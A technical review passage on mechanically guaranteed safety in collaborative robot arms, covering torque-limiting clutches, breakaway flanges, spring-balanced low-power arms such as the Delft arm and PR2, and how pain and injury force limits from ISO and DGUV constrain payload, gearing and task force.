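Adjustable clutches can be set higher for heavy jobs, but they give up some intrinsic safety because a faulty controller could command the highest setting. The guaranteed limit is therefore the most torque the clutch can hold. For slow contact, as Lauzier acknowledges, limiting the motor's current has the same effect as lowering the clutch's threshold, and a fixed clutch with a current limit might be simpler and cheaper.

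Zhang instead proposes building several limiters with constant thresholds into the arm. *Optimal Design of Safe Planar Manipulators Using Passive Torque Limiters* uses more limiters than motorised joints to reduce the effect of posture. This keeps the protection out of the software but adds parts that can slip. *Implementation of Intrinsic Safety Function on A Collaborative Robot* (Yang, Schmitz and colleagues, 2022) describes Nicebot-5, a complete arm with an adjustable electrical friction clutch in each of its six joints.

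### Limiting force at the hand

Posture stops mattering if the fuse sits next to the tool. Lauzier designed such a device for robots that hang from overhead rails, where usually only the tool can reach a person. In its simplest form, the tool hangs from two parallel legs with a clutch at one of the pivots. A sideways push swings the legs while the tool stays level, and

torque on the clutch = push × length of the legs

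The force needed to trip the clutch is the same at whatever height the push lands. With a single hinge, a push close to the hinge would need far more force to trip the clutch than one at the tip of the tool. After a collision, gravity swings the tool back into place.

Versions with more legs and clutches respond to pushes in two or three directions. The two-direction version doesn't respond to vertical forces, so the weight of the load doesn't count toward its threshold, but it gives no protection if the tool comes down on someone. In the three-direction version, the force available in every direction is at most 58% of the largest force the device lets through.

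Lauzier considered a robot that fits car wheels. The tool and wheel together weigh 15 kg, and the device caps the force at 150 N, the limit in the 2006 edition of ISO 10218. That leaves 87 N in every direction, enough to accelerate the load at 5.8 m/s². At higher accelerations, the load's inertia would trip the clutches. A spring or counterweight also has to support the load, because its weight of 147 N would otherwise leave almost no force for the task.

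The 150 N cap applies to pressing, but in an impact the 15 kg beyond the clutches still arrives at full speed. At 1 m/s, it would hit an upper jaw with about 1,200 N by the clamped-impact formula, nearly twice the force needed to break it. The rest of the robot also has to stop before the legs reach the end of their travel. Braking from 1 m/s at 5.8 m/s² takes about 9 cm and requires a working sensor and brake.

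A small two-direction prototype behaved roughly as planned. With its clutches set to slip at 40 N, it tripped at about 40 N plus the force absorbed by friction in its hinges. Friction also rose under diagonal pushes, so the force available in every direction was 56% of the largest force, compared with 71% in theory.

### Measured collisions

In the DLR crash tests, a breakaway flange on the smallest KUKA robot reduced the impacting mass from 12 kg to 1.4 kg, which is why that robot's Head Injury Criterion (HIC) was lower than the much lighter DLR arm's. By the impact formulas, the smaller mass lowers the force by about 40% on a free head and by two thirds on a clamped one.

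This result depends on a light tool. With 5 kg of gripper and load beyond the flange, the force on a free head would be only 14% lower than with the full 12 kg. Haddadin and colleagues didn't test the flange on a clamped head, and their clamping simulations assumed a robot without one. The flange also triggers an emergency stop. This matters more when the person can't move away, because the wrist keeps moving toward them after the tool gives way.

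Lauzier measured how well clutches protect against both impact and crushing. He fitted his four clutches to a four-joint arm and drove it into a rigid obstacle with a force sensor. At 6.5 cm/s, with the clutches set to slip at about 21.6 N at the hand, they slipped at slightly more than that. At 1.17 m/s, with a setting of 18 N, the force peaked at about 130 N, then fell to about 18 N. He had switched off the automatic stop for this run, so the motor kept pushing until someone stopped it by hand. The clutch alone limited the force after the peak, which is good evidence of intrinsic protection against crushing. But the peak itself was about seven times the setting, and it came from the link beyond the clutch.

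Padding can reduce that peak. In the simulations at 2 m/s, a 1 cm silicone cover reduced it more than any fuse or spring in the joint when the head was free to move. When the head was clamped, a fuse or spring reduced it more, because the cover had flattened by the time the force reached about 1,000 N.

The clutches were less accurate than they appeared in the slow test. When Lauzier pushed on the hand from many directions, he estimated that they slipped at torques 16 to 52% above their settings, so the arm could exert more force than intended. He suspected that sideways loads on the clutches added friction, and he recommended ball bearings and a stiffer structure. Giannaccini (2014), in *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, had a similar problem with a collapsing joint for a household arm. Its threshold could be adjusted during use, but the measured values differed from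 the mathematical model, most of all at high settings. A maker claiming a force limit should therefore measure it on the finished arm, in several postures.

### After the fuse trips

A joint that releases can drop the arm. Ball limiters and collapsing joints transmit much less torque after they trip, possibly too little to hold up the links, and a magnetorheological clutch releases if its current fails. A friction clutch is safer in this respect because it keeps transmitting torque up to its threshold. Springs that press the discs together can keep a friction clutch engaged without power, and a permanent magnet can do the same for a magnetorheological clutch.

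Balancing the arm's weight leaves more of the clutch's torque threshold for useful work. Lauzier had to add a counterweight to his arm because its weight would otherwise have taken up to about 15 N·m of the second clutch's 20 N·m threshold.

A clutch that supports the arm's weight can also keep the arm pressed against a person. In the slow collision test, the arm hit the obstacle while moving downwards. The clutch slipped and the motors stopped, but the force hardly fell because the arm's weight was still resting on the sensor.

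Someone then has to reset the joint. On the Laval arm, a light sensor detects the slip and the controller cuts the motor current. The operator presses a button that loosens the clutches that slipped and tightens the others, then pushes the links back until the sensors detect that they are aligned. A second button restarts the robot. This reset is a minor nuisance after a real collision, but a serious one if the clutch slips whenever the arm brakes hard or picks up a slightly heavier box. A higher slip threshold would prevent these false trips, but it would also raise the force on a trapped person.

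Wear matters less if the clutch rarely slips. Lauzier could use thin aluminium discs, which grip well but wear quickly, because his clutches slip only in collisions and only through a small angle. A clutch that slips many times a shift would need tougher discs, and its threshold would need checking as they wear.

A fuse's position determines which contacts it covers. A breakaway mount does not protect a person whom the robot's elbow strikes or pins against a wall. Clutches at every joint cover more of the arm, but as Université Laval's *Force Limiting Devices* explains, they limit forces only in directions the robot can move. A blow whose line of force passes through a joint's axis puts no torque on that joint's clutch, so the clutch stays locked and does not limit the force.

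## Weak motors and spring-balanced arms

A motor that is too weak to hurt anyone needs no clutch to limit its force, so nobody has to reset the arm after a clutch trips. But most of a motor's strength normally goes into holding up the arm and its load, so a very weak motor can lift almost nothing unless something else carries the weight. Vermeulen and Wisse, at Delft University of Technology, used springs to carry it. Their arm is the most fully developed example of the strict approach, in which no command to the motors may cause pain.

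### From a pain threshold to limits on force and speed

In the pain studies that Vermeulen and Wisse reviewed, the most sensitive place was the temple, where slow pressing began to hurt at 150 kPa. They set their own limit at 100 kPa. They assumed that a rounded shell with a soft rubber cover would touch at least 5 cm² of skin, which gives

pressing limit = 100 kPa × 5 cm² = 50 N

Skin tolerates more pressure when it rises quickly. For fast loading the temple's threshold was 250 kPa, so

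impact limit = 250 kPa × 5 cm² = 125 N

The impact formula converts the second limit into a speed. For a cover with a stiffness of 5,000 N/m and a 3.5 kg head,

maximum speed = 0.95 × √((mR + 3.5) ÷ mR)

with the arm's effective mass mR in kilograms and the speed in metres per second. A hand with an effective mass of 2 kg may therefore move at 1.57 m/s.

The impact limit has no safety margin, because it equals the reported threshold. The pressing limit has some margin, but at one body point the most sensitive 5% of Han and colleagues' volunteers felt pain at 70 kPa or less. Both limits depend on the contact area. A corner touching only 1 cm² would exert 100 kPa with a force of 10 N.

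### Why gravity defeats an unbalanced arm

Vermeulen and Wisse originally intended their arm for harvesting and processing fruit and vegetables, with a payload of 1.2 kg. They added 0.8 kg for the hand and arm, and first considered a plain 2 kg mass at the end of a 0.8 m rod. Holding the rod level takes

torque = m × g × l = 2 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 16 N·m

A motor that can produce this torque upwards can also produce it downwards. The weight then pulls the same way as the motor, and the total doubles to 32 N·m. At the hand this gives

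downward force = 2 × m × g ≈ 39 N

which is twice the load's weight, however long the arm is. The force is higher closer to the shoulder, and it exceeds 50 N anywhere within 64 cm of the joint, or 80% of the arm's length. Once the mass passes about 2.5 kg, even the hand can press with more than 50 N.

The speed is worse. If the rod starts upright and the motor drives it through half a turn to the bottom,

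½ × m × v² = 2 × m × g × l + π × torque

and the mass arrives at 9.0 m/s, almost six times the permitted speed. This calculation assumes that the motor keeps its full torque at any speed. A highly geared motor can't do that, so 9 m/s is probably too high for a real arm of this kind. But gravity alone would bring the mass to 5.6 m/s if the gears let it fall freely.

Gravity takes up a larger share of the torque in slow arms than in fast ones. For a uniform arm that speeds up and slows down smoothly, Whitney derived

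peak holding torque ÷ peak accelerating torque = 3 × g × angle moved ÷ (2 × length × top speed²)

with the angle in radians and the speed in radians per second. A 60 cm arm that swings through half a turn and peaks at one revolution per second needs 1.9 times as much torque to hold itself up as to accelerate. For an 0.8 m arm that turns through one radian at up to 1 rad/s, roughly the Delft arm's pace, the ratio is 18. An arm slow enough to be harmless therefore has the most to gain from balancing.

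### How a spring cancels the weight

A counterweight on the far side of the joint would balance the arm, but Vermeulen and Wisse rejected it because it adds inertia. The added inertia can be small, though. By Whitney's formulas, a 10 kg counterweight 16 cm behind the joint would balance 2 kg at 0.8 m and raise the inertia by just 20%. The larger drawback is that the moving parts would weigh six times as much.

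A spring does the same job with far less mass, as in the classic desk lamp to which TU Delft's *Statically balanced arms* compares the design. Suppose a lever carries a mass m at distance l from its pivot. One end of a spring pulls on the lever at distance r from the pivot, and the other end is fixed at a height a directly above the pivot. If θ is the lever's angle from upright, the square of the spring's length is a² + r² − 2 × a × r × cos θ. A spring of stiffness k whose force is proportional to its whole length stores k ÷ 2 times that, so

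total energy = m × g × l × cos θ + ½ × k × (a² + r²) − a × k × r × cos θ

The angle drops out of this sum if

m × g × l = a × k × r

The spring then takes up exactly the energy that the mass gives out as it sinks, so the total energy is the same in every position. The lever stays wherever it is left, and the motor only has to overcome friction and accelerate the lever. Ordinary springs have some length even when they exert no force, so Vermeulen and Wisse ran cables over pulleys to make theirs behave like the ideal spring.

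The arm has three joints at the shoulder and one at the elbow, and needs two sets of springs. With the full load and the arm stretched out level, the two sets supply 9.4 and 8.5 N·m, a total of about 18 N·m, which is twice what the strongest motor can produce. With an empty hand, the arm needs only about 8.4 N·m, so a fixed setting can't suit both cases. The quantity *a* is the easiest to change. A motor-driven screw adjusts it by sliding the fixed ends of both sets up to 112 mm along a rail, which covers the whole range of loads.

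### What the prototype achieved

With the springs carrying the weight, 4.5 W motors were enough for the two main shoulder joints and 2.5 W motors for the other two joints. Vermeulen and Wisse tested three movements with 2 kg at the end of the arm, including 0.8 kg to represent the hand. TU Delft gives the full 2 kg as the payload. Swinging the load 0.8 m sideways took 1.3 s, and moving it up or down took about 1.5 s. Extending the arm took 2.1 s, longer than their 1.5 s target, but they expected better control to fix this.

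They then swung the arm into a 3.5 kg stand-in for a head at up to 0.94 m/s. The highest force was 107 N in 16 collisions through a spring slightly stiffer than the planned cover, and 116 N in 22 collisions through 10 mm of heavily damped foam. Less damped foams had flattened completely in small trials and let the full shock through.

Both peaks are below the 125 N limit, but only one motor was driving the arm. The worst command runs both main shoulder motors and the elbow motor together. Vermeulen and Wisse chose the gearing to keep the hand near 1.65 m/s in that case, which is within their model's limit. But the measured forces were higher than the model's impact formula predicts, which is about 80 N for a 2 kg effective mass at 0.94 m/s. The arm's links and rotors may have added to the effective mass, and flexing may have made the hand move faster than the motor sensors indicated. If force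 rises in proportion to speed, a blow at 1.65 m/s would reach about 190 N. That would hurt by their own criterion, though it is less than a third of the force that breaks an upper jaw. The tests better support the claim that the arm can't seriously injure anyone with a blunt blow than the claim that it can't cause pain.

The pressing limit holds over most of the arm. Vermeulen and Wisse calculated from the torques they measured that the force stays below 50 N from 22 cm beyond the shoulder to the elbow, and from 10 cm beyond the elbow to the hand. At the hand, their method gives about 21 N. Lens and von Stryk calculated a similar force, 25 N, for one posture of the BioRob, which carries 2 kg. Vermeulen and Wisse proposed spherical covers near the joints to keep a person's body away from the axis. The shoulder cover would have a radius of up to 25 cm, which they considered just feasible.

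They put off dealing with the nearly straight posture until a later prototype, but the two-link formula suggests that the problem is small for motors this weak. With the elbow motor's measured torque of 2.7 N·m and links 0.4 m long, the outward force exceeds 50 N only when the elbow is within about 16 degrees of straight. A mechanical stop at that angle would remove the hazard and shorten the arm's reach by less than 1 cm.

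Vermeulen and Wisse left the motor that adjusts the springs out of their safety calculations and didn't run it during the tests, which is a more serious gap. A faulty controller could slide the springs to the empty-hand setting while the arm holds a full load. With the arm stretched out level, the unbalanced weight would then add 9.4 N·m to the 7.9 N·m that the motor for vertical movement can produce. That joint alone could press with more than 50 N anywhere along the first 35 cm of the arm, up from the first 16 cm.

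### A dropped load or a broken spring

A balanced arm that loses its load flies upwards, because the springs still pull as if the load were there. The upward force at the hand equals the weight of whatever fell. In the Delft arm this is 12 N, or 9.4 N·m at the shoulder with the arm level. The shoulder motor's 7.9 N·m can't quite hold the arm down without friction. If the hand rises by half a metre, the springs release 5.9 J, compared with the 2.5 J carried by a 2 kg hand at its permitted speed of 1.57 m/s. Friction and the inertia of the geared motors would absorb part of the springs' energy, but Vermeulen and Wisse didn't calculate or test this case.

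The hazard is well known from spring-balanced arms that hold heavy tools for factory workers. Equipois' *Arm Operator's Reference*, the manual for an arm that carries up to 36 pounds (16 kg), warns that an unloaded arm "rises forcefully" and can injure someone. Such an arm would push up with as much as 160 N if its springs were set for the full load and nothing was attached. Equipois tells users to set the arm for a lighter tool before they remove the heavier one. A robot would likewise have to adjust its springs before it released each object, which would require working software.

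If the Delft arm's springs were permanently set for half the payload, they would need no adjustment, and the imbalance would never exceed 4.7 N·m in either direction. The motor could hold that, and no command could make the imbalance worse. But correcting it would use more than half of the motor's torque, so the arm would move more slowly.

If a spring or cable breaks, the arm falls instead of rising. Each set in the Delft arm contains two springs, one inside the other, so one broken spring would leave part of the support in place. But both sets pull on the same sliding carriage, and a failure there could release them together. With a full load and the arm level, the weight and the motor would then together produce about 26 N·m, enough to press with more than 50 N anywhere along the first 52 cm of the arm. This torque is closer to that of the unbalanced design than to that of the working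 balanced arm.

The springs are also dangerous to anyone who works on the arm, because they stay loaded with the power off. A robot joint's series spring, by contrast, relaxes when the motor stops pushing. At their greatest extension, the Delft arm's two sets of springs hold roughly 15 and 9 J. *A Portable and Passive Gravity Compensation Arm Support for Drone Teleoperation* (2021) describes a wearable support with the same problem. Its designers added an insert that locks the spring when nobody is wearing the device, and the insert can't come out while the spring is pressing on it.

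Despite these hazards, a balanced arm has the advantage that it doesn't collapse when its power fails. *A soft micron accuracy robot design and clinical validation for retinal surgery* describes an eye-surgery robot in which balancing springs and the drag of the unpowered motors hold the instrument still at any angle.

### Balanced arms with stronger motors

Whitney's arm for Disney Research is designed to balance a shoulder that moves like a person's. Many earlier balanced shoulders have a singular configuration when the upper arm hangs straight down, a posture people use often. Others have a spring above the shoulder that gets in the way when the arm reaches up. Whitney used a differential, a mechanism that combines two rotations, to split one counterweight into two. The weights turn together when the arm swings forwards and in opposite directions when it lifts sideways. Belts connect them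 to the shoulder, so the weights and motors can sit low in the torso.

The balance is exact in theory, and the prototype shows that the shoulder works, since it held its position after Whitney removed the motors. But its counterweights weigh 456 g in total and balance at most 0.13 N·m, less than a hundredth of what the Delft arm's springs supply. Whitney didn't measure the prototype's payload or the force of a collision, so we don't know how much a safe arm of this kind could carry.

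The PR2, a two-armed research robot, has springs that carry the weight of its arms but not of the payload. According to Willow Garage's *PR2 User Manual* (2012), the motors therefore need only be strong enough to hold the payload, and the arms "simply cannot push very hard". However, the first four joints of each arm have 150 W motors, and the software limits each joint to 30 N·m, which is enough to exert 50 N at 60 cm from the axis and 300 N at 10 cm. Electronics also limit the motor current, but neither limit is mechanical.

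The PR2's torso can also injure people, even though a gas spring carries most of its weight. The drive that raises and lowers it is so inefficient that the controller has to command forces of about 1,000 N to move it, and the drive's large gear reduction lets it exert high forces. The manual warns that the torso can crush a person against the base as it descends. The arm springs need regular maintenance. The ROS Wiki describes a test in which the robot moves its arms to check their balance and a program then recommends how far to turn each adjuster.

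Springs that support only the arm's own weight can still help a great deal, because a robot's own mass is usually much greater than its payload (Kim and Song, 2014). But the motors must still be strong enough to lift the payload, so the motors and payload together can press down with twice the payload's weight. Designers can also use the freed torque to carry more instead of fitting weaker motors. *Calibration of link-type counterbalance mechanism attached to a robot arm* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues) presents balancing as a way to raise a cobot's payload with the same motors and gears. Doosan Robotics sells balanced cobots that lift up to 25 kg. If the springs carry only the arm, the motors and a full load could together press down with about 490 N. Doosan also fits six torque sensors, so much of the protection is active.

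Japan's regulations encouraged a different compromise, because they exempted robots with motors rated at 80 W or less from the rules that separate robots from workers. *Low-Power 80W Energy-Saving Robot which can collaborate with human safety and comfortably* (Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers, 2016) describes a Toyota robot that loads spare tyres into cars and qualified for the exemption while carrying up to 25 kg. Springs balance the lifting axis, and the other joints turn about vertical axes, so gravity puts no torque on them.

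A limit on power doesn't limit force. Ignoring losses, an 80 W motor can push with 160 N at 0.5 m/s or with 800 N at 0.1 m/s, depending on the gearing. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2014) measured the force that motors of about 80 W exert on an operator, to assess the risk. Toyota's engineers evidently saw a need for more protection, since they added software that estimates outside forces from the motor current and stops the robot while the force on the person is below 70 N. The force stays below that figure only if the controller works. By then the wattage rule was no longer the only route to shared workspaces, since Japan had amended its regulations in December 2013 to allow collaborative operation, as Saito, Hoshi and colleagues (2015) report in *Global harmonization of safety regulations for the use of industrial robots*.

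Arms for the home carry much less. In *5 DOF Home Robot Arm based on Counterbalance Mechanism*, Jae-Bok Song's group at Korea University balanced the two joints that bear the most weight, so that small motors could handle a 2 kg payload. Toyota's Human Support Robot carries 1.2 kg, the same as the Delft arm. Yamamoto, Terada and colleagues (2019) report in *Development of Human Support Robot as the research platform* that its motors are 14 to 40 W and that springs take at least 40% of the load on one joint. They calculated that the whole robot, with extra equipment, has at most 3.24 J of kinetic energy when it drives into something. A bare, rigid part of the base could still hit a hand trapped against a wall with about 700 N of force, according to the clamped-impact formula.

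The simplest way to avoid the doubled force is to use a motor that can only lift. *Smart Assistive Architecture for the Integration of IoT Devices* describes an arm that holds a 770 g tablet computer for a patient. Weak motors raise the arm by pulling on threads and lower it by letting them out. Because threads can't push, the arm can press down with no more than the tablet's weight, about 8 N, whatever the controller does, as long as the arm's own weight stays balanced.

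| Arm | Payload | Motors | What carries the weight | Force on a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delft arm | 1.2 kg | 2.5 and 4.5 W | Springs, adjusted to the load | 116 N peak at 0.94 m/s; about 21 N pressing at the hand |
| Disney arm | Not measured | – | Counterweights | Not measured |
| PR2 | – | 150 W in the first four joints | Springs, for the arm only | 300 N at 10 cm from a joint, at the software limit |
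| Human Support Robot | 1.2 kg | 14 to 40 W | Springs, for part of the load on one joint | – |
| Toyota tyre robot | 25 kg | Up to 80 W | Springs on the lifting axis | Under 70 N with working control |
| Tablet arm | 0.77 kg | – | Linkages, for the arm only | About 8 N downwards |

Engineers are still looking for better ways to balance a changing load. *Modeling and Generative-AI-Based Design of Load-Adaptive Gravity Balancing Mechanisms* (2026) addresses this problem. *Nonlinear gear spring design for gravity balancing of robotic manipulators* presents an arm with a 1 kg payload and a 54 cm reach, whose springs cut motor torque by 72.8% on average. *Development of two DOF simultaneous gravity compensator* reports a similar average reduction of 71.58% for a mechanism that balances two joints at once. A harmless motor must still be strong enough for the posture and load that the springs balance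 worst, so these averages are not enough to size it.

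## How task force uses up the safety margin

Springs can carry an arm's load, but motors have to supply the force for tasks such as pulling open a stiff door or pushing a plug into a socket. Motors strong enough for these tasks can push just as hard on a person.

### One force for workpieces and people

The conflict follows from three premises:

1. To do its job, a robot must be able to press a workpiece with some force F, at a certain point and in a certain direction and posture.
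2. If a body part that can't move away takes the workpiece's place, the robot can press on it with the same force F.
3. An intrinsic limit holds whatever the controller commands, so it can't be lower for a person than for a workpiece.

If a job requires a force F, the robot's intrinsic force limit must be at least F. The robot can then also press a person with F, so a limit on force alone can't prevent this without also preventing the job.

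This is a problem only if F is more than a person can tolerate. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German accident insurers, gives the pressing limits that ISO adopted: 65 N for the face, 110 N for the abdomen, 140 N for the chest and hands, and 220 N for the thighs and knees. A robot whose job never takes more than 65 N can meet all of these limits at its hand. If the job takes more than 220 N, the robot can't meet any of them, and between 65 N and 220 N, whether it meets the limits that apply depends on which body parts it can trap.

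Limits are also easier to meet at the hand than elsewhere on the arm. The same joint torque produces more force closer to the joint's axis, so the torque needed for even a modest task force can produce a force that exceeds the limit near the joint, unless a cover keeps people away from it.

### Ways around the argument

The second premise depends on a person being able to take the workpiece's place exactly. Designers can try to prevent that or make the same force less harmful when it happens.

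One way to preserve the safety margin is to spread the force over a larger area of skin. A drill tip may concentrate 100 N on a square millimetre of metal, while a padded housing spreads the same force over 20 cm² of skin, a harmless 5 N/cm². This works only if the housing, rather than the tip, touches the person.

DGUV's limits leave little room for this exception, because a contact fails if it exceeds either the pressure limit or the force limit. For the back of the dominant hand, these limits are 200 N/cm² and 140 N. An evenly spread force of 140 N reaches the pressure limit at 0.7 cm². Over any larger area, the force limit is the tighter one, so spreading the force further doesn't allow more force. For the other body parts in the table, the force limit becomes the tighter one at between about 0.5 and 1.3 cm². Real contact is uneven, so in practice the area needed is somewhat larger. DGUV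 keeps the separate force limit because a soft, broad push can still overload deeper tissue or knock someone over.

Zanella and colleagues would allow higher forces. They take the listed limits to assume a contact area of at most 1 cm², and advise raising them in proportion when the actual area is larger. This is hard to reconcile with DGUV's account, which traces the force limits to a separate review of 180 sources on injury and states no link to contact area.

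Soft padding lets a robot move faster. For a KUKA iiwa that might trap a hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives a permitted speed of 0.16 m/s by ISO's formula, and 0.32 m/s when the formula includes a soft skin's compression. But padding doesn't reduce the force of a sustained press, because the motors press as hard as before once the skin has compressed.

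A more complete solution is to contain the force inside the tool. A C-shaped press, with a fixed jaw on one side of the workpiece and a moving jaw on the other, can squeeze with 500 N while its own frame carries the reaction, so the arm only has to hold the tool up. If the gap between the jaws is too narrow for a finger, the press can't squeeze anyone. The arm can stay weak, and the protection is entirely mechanical. But the tool has to reach both sides of the workpiece, and its weight counts as payload. Ordinary grippers also contain their force, but most have to open wider than a finger to be useful.

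Other jobs need a large force in one direction only. A vertical slide can press a tool down hard while weak motors move it sideways, so only someone underneath is exposed to the large force. A jointed arm can't separate directions as well, because the shoulder torque that lifts a load when the arm is level pushes sideways when the arm hangs down.

*The Design of Stretch* (Kemp, Edsinger and colleagues, 2021) describes a household robot with a lift that raises and lowers a telescoping arm, which extends horizontally. In such a layout the lift carries the weight, so the motor that extends the arm can be weak. A wheeled robot can also pull a door open by hooking its hand over the handle, keeping its arm nearly straight and driving backwards. A straight arm under tension needs hardly any torque at its elbow. The wheels supply the force instead, which moves the hazard from the arm to the base.

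Designers can also keep the robot away from the most sensitive body parts. DGUV says the system's layout should rule out contact with the head, and any unavoidable clamping should affect only the arms and hands. Restricting contact this way raises the lowest applicable limit on pressing force from 65 to 140 N. Mechanical stops can keep the robot low without relying on software. But people bend down, and DGUV's list of foreseeable situations includes leaning into the work area and picking up falling parts.

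Finally, some jobs need force only for a moment. In a clamping test, DGUV lets the first peak reach the limit for brief contact, which is 280 N for a hand, and applies the 140 N limit to the force that remains. A robot that seats a part with 250 N taps could therefore pass, while one that pushed steadily with 250 N would fail. To count as intrinsically safe, the tapping mechanism must be unable to keep pushing. The speed calculations for trapped hands described earlier are stricter than the clamping test because they apply the 140 N limit from the start.

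### A heavier load means a slower arm

Carrying a payload uses up some of the safety margin even if the robot doesn't press on anything, because ISO's estimate of effective mass counts the payload in full.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the specification's values for each body region. The chest has a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and an effective mass of 40 kg, while the hand has a stiffness of 75,000 N/m and a mass of 0.6 kg by itself. The table uses these values in the impact formulas for a robot arm with an effective mass of 3 kg when empty. The force limit is 280 N for free impacts and 140 N for the trapped hand.

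| Payload | Effective mass | Permitted speed, free chest | Permitted speed, free hand | Permitted speed, trapped hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 kg | 1.06 m/s | 1.45 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| 5 kg | 8 kg | 0.69 m/s | 1.37 m/s | 0.18 m/s |
| 20 kg | 23 kg | 0.46 m/s | 1.34 m/s | 0.11 m/s |

A 20 kg payload cuts the arm's permitted speed by more than half near a chest and by almost two thirds near a trapped hand. It has little effect on the permitted speed near a free hand, which is so light that even the empty arm produces nearly the maximum force. The permitted speed near a free chest never falls below 0.28 m/s, however heavy the load, but there is no such minimum for a trapped hand.

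These figures make the heavy load look safer than it is, because an arm that can lift 20 kg would have an effective mass well above 3 kg. DGUV concludes that large, angular and heavy workpieces are unsuited to this kind of collaboration, since their inertia normally pushes force and pressure over the limits.

Carrying loads limits the speed of an intrinsically safe arm even more. Software can slow an arm down when it picks something up and speed it up again afterwards, but a top speed fixed by motors and gears has to be safe with the heaviest load. An arm built to carry 20 kg would therefore be limited to 0.46 m/s near a person's chest even when it carries nothing.

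A better drive can remove only part of the added mass. Zinn and colleagues calculated that the two-motor design cut collision impulse about fivefold with a 1 kg load and about tenfold with a 10 kg load. But the springs isolate only the motors' inertia, so the load in the hand still strikes with its full mass.

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi try to reduce the effective mass with software instead. Their controller makes the arm respond to outside forces as if it were lighter in its direction of travel, and in simulation this allowed higher speeds within ISO's limits. The method suits a chest better than a head because the controller has more time to act. By the spring model, the force of a 3 kg arm peaks after about 17 milliseconds on a chest and 5 on a forehead. But this is active safety, and if it fails, the arm hits the person with its real mass at the higher speed.

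### How much an unbalanced arm can lift

Without balancing springs, a load uses up the pressing margin quickly. Since an unbalanced arm can press down with twice the weight it holds up, the largest mass that stays within a pressing limit is

largest mass = force limit ÷ (2 × g)

The resulting mass limits are 3.3 kg for the face, 7.1 kg for a hand or chest and 11.2 kg for a thigh. These limits include the arm's own mass, counted as an equivalent mass at the robot's hand. If the arm accounts for 2 kg, the payload can be at most 1.3 kg within the face limit and 5.1 kg within the hand and chest limit.

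A real arm also needs spare torque to accelerate. If the motors are 50% stronger than needed to hold the load, those payloads fall to about 0.7 and 3.7 kg. These limits also apply only at the hand. Halfway along the arm, the same torque produces twice the force, so the total mass would have to be half as large.

Motors that can only lift would roughly double these figures, since only the weight would then press down. A 14 kg load resting on a trapped hand presses on it with about 140 N by itself. Springs that carry the whole load leave even more margin, because the motors then only have to accelerate it. Accelerating a balanced 20 kg load at 1 m/s² takes 20 N, ignoring friction. Balancing is the most effective way to recover the safety margin used up by lifting, but it doesn't help with pushing or pulling jobs. Also, if a balanced arm drops a 20 kg load, its springs push the arm upwards with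 196 N.

### More force from the same motor

Gearing is the cheapest way to make an arm stronger, but reflected inertia rises with the square of the gear ratio, which makes the arm much less safe at a given speed. However, the same gearing also lowers the arm's top speed, and an intrinsic limit has to be judged at top speed.

An example arm can press with 50 N and move at up to 1 m/s. Its links contribute 2 kg to the effective mass at the hand, and its rotor contributes 1 kg. The table compares two ways to double the pressing force.

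| Drive | Pressing force | Effective mass | Top speed | Peak force on a free chest at top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 N | 3 kg | 1 m/s | 264 N |
| Same motor, twice the gear ratio | 100 N | 6 kg | 0.5 m/s | 181 N |
| Two motors, original gear ratio | 100 N | 4 kg | 1 m/s | 302 N |

Doubling the gear ratio quadruples the rotor's contribution to the arm's effective inertia but makes the worst impact gentler. At top speed, the rotor has the same kinetic energy whatever the gearing, while the links move half as fast and so have a quarter as much kinetic energy as before. Adding a second motor only doubles the rotor contribution, but the arm's top speed stays the same, and its worst impact exceeds the 280 N limit for a brief blow to the chest.

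Higher gearing therefore reduces both the pressing margin and the arm's speed. It reduces the impact margin only if the designer then restores the speed. With a faster motor of the same rotor inertia, the geared-up arm would return to 1 m/s and strike the chest with 361 N. With either motor, the arm presses with 100 N, which is over the limit for a face. Vermeulen and Wisse faced the same choice once springs supported their arm's weight. More torque would have made the arm faster but also made it press harder, and they stopped at the level they considered just acceptable.

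### What everyday jobs require

Many household jobs take less force than these limits allow. *Improving robot manipulation with data-driven object-centric models of everyday forces* (Jain and Kemp, 2013) used measurements taken as people pulled doors open with a force-sensing hook in six homes and an office. A kitchen cabinet took less than 5 N to start opening, and a spring-loaded door took about 60 N. A refrigerator resisted most at the start, because of its magnetic seal, while the spring-loaded door resisted throughout.

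Two people and two quite different robots applied very similar forces to the same door. So the force a job requires depends mostly on the object, and a designer can't reduce it by building a gentler robot. The pulls were slow, with the handle moving at 18 cm/s on average. The figures include only the force along the handle's path, so a robot that pulls at an awkward angle needs more.

The table adds other measurements and some calculated values. For the jar, suppose that the lid is 7 cm across and takes 4 N·m to turn, and that two fingers grip it with a friction coefficient of 0.5.

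| Job | Force | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling open a kitchen cabinet | Under 5 N | Measured |
| Pushing a door partly open | About 5 N or less | Calculated maximum push of a flying robot that did it |
| Working a car's inside door handle | Up to 15 N | Measured on five car doors |
| Lifting a 5 kg shopping bag | 49 N | Weight |
| Pulling open a spring-loaded door | About 60 N | Measured |
| Gripping the jar lid | 114 N from each finger | Calculated |
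| Lifting a 70 kg patient | 687 N | Weight |

The flying robot's figure comes from *Hand-like autonomous flying robot for airborne grasping and interaction*. The figure for car doors comes from *Explorative Study on the Use of Curauá Reinforced Polypropylene Composites*, in which researchers needed a design load for a plastic handle.

The Delft arm, which presses with about 21 N at the hand, could manage the cabinet and the car handle but not the spring-loaded door. An arm designed to ISO's 140 N limit for hands could open every door in the table. A strict limit based on pain therefore rules out more doors than a limit that only prevents injury, which rules out very few.

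Lifting leaves a smaller safety margin. If an unbalanced arm has an equivalent mass of 2 kg at the hand and is strong enough to lift the 5 kg bag, it can also press down with 137 N, just within the limit for a person's hand. A 10 kg bag raises that force to 235 N, above every limit in DGUV's table.

Opening the jar takes a strong grip, but the arm bears only the 4 N·m twist. If a second hand holds the jar, the twist passes between the two hands and barely loads the shoulders. A robot with weak arms and a strong gripper can therefore open jars, but the gripper could hurt a finger caught in it.

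The force needed for assembly work varies too much for one typical figure. Seating a plug with 50 N uses no more of the safety margin than opening a stiff door. If a plug needs 200 N of steady pushing, the force exceeds the limit for hands, and the job requires either a tool that contains the force or a way to keep hands out.

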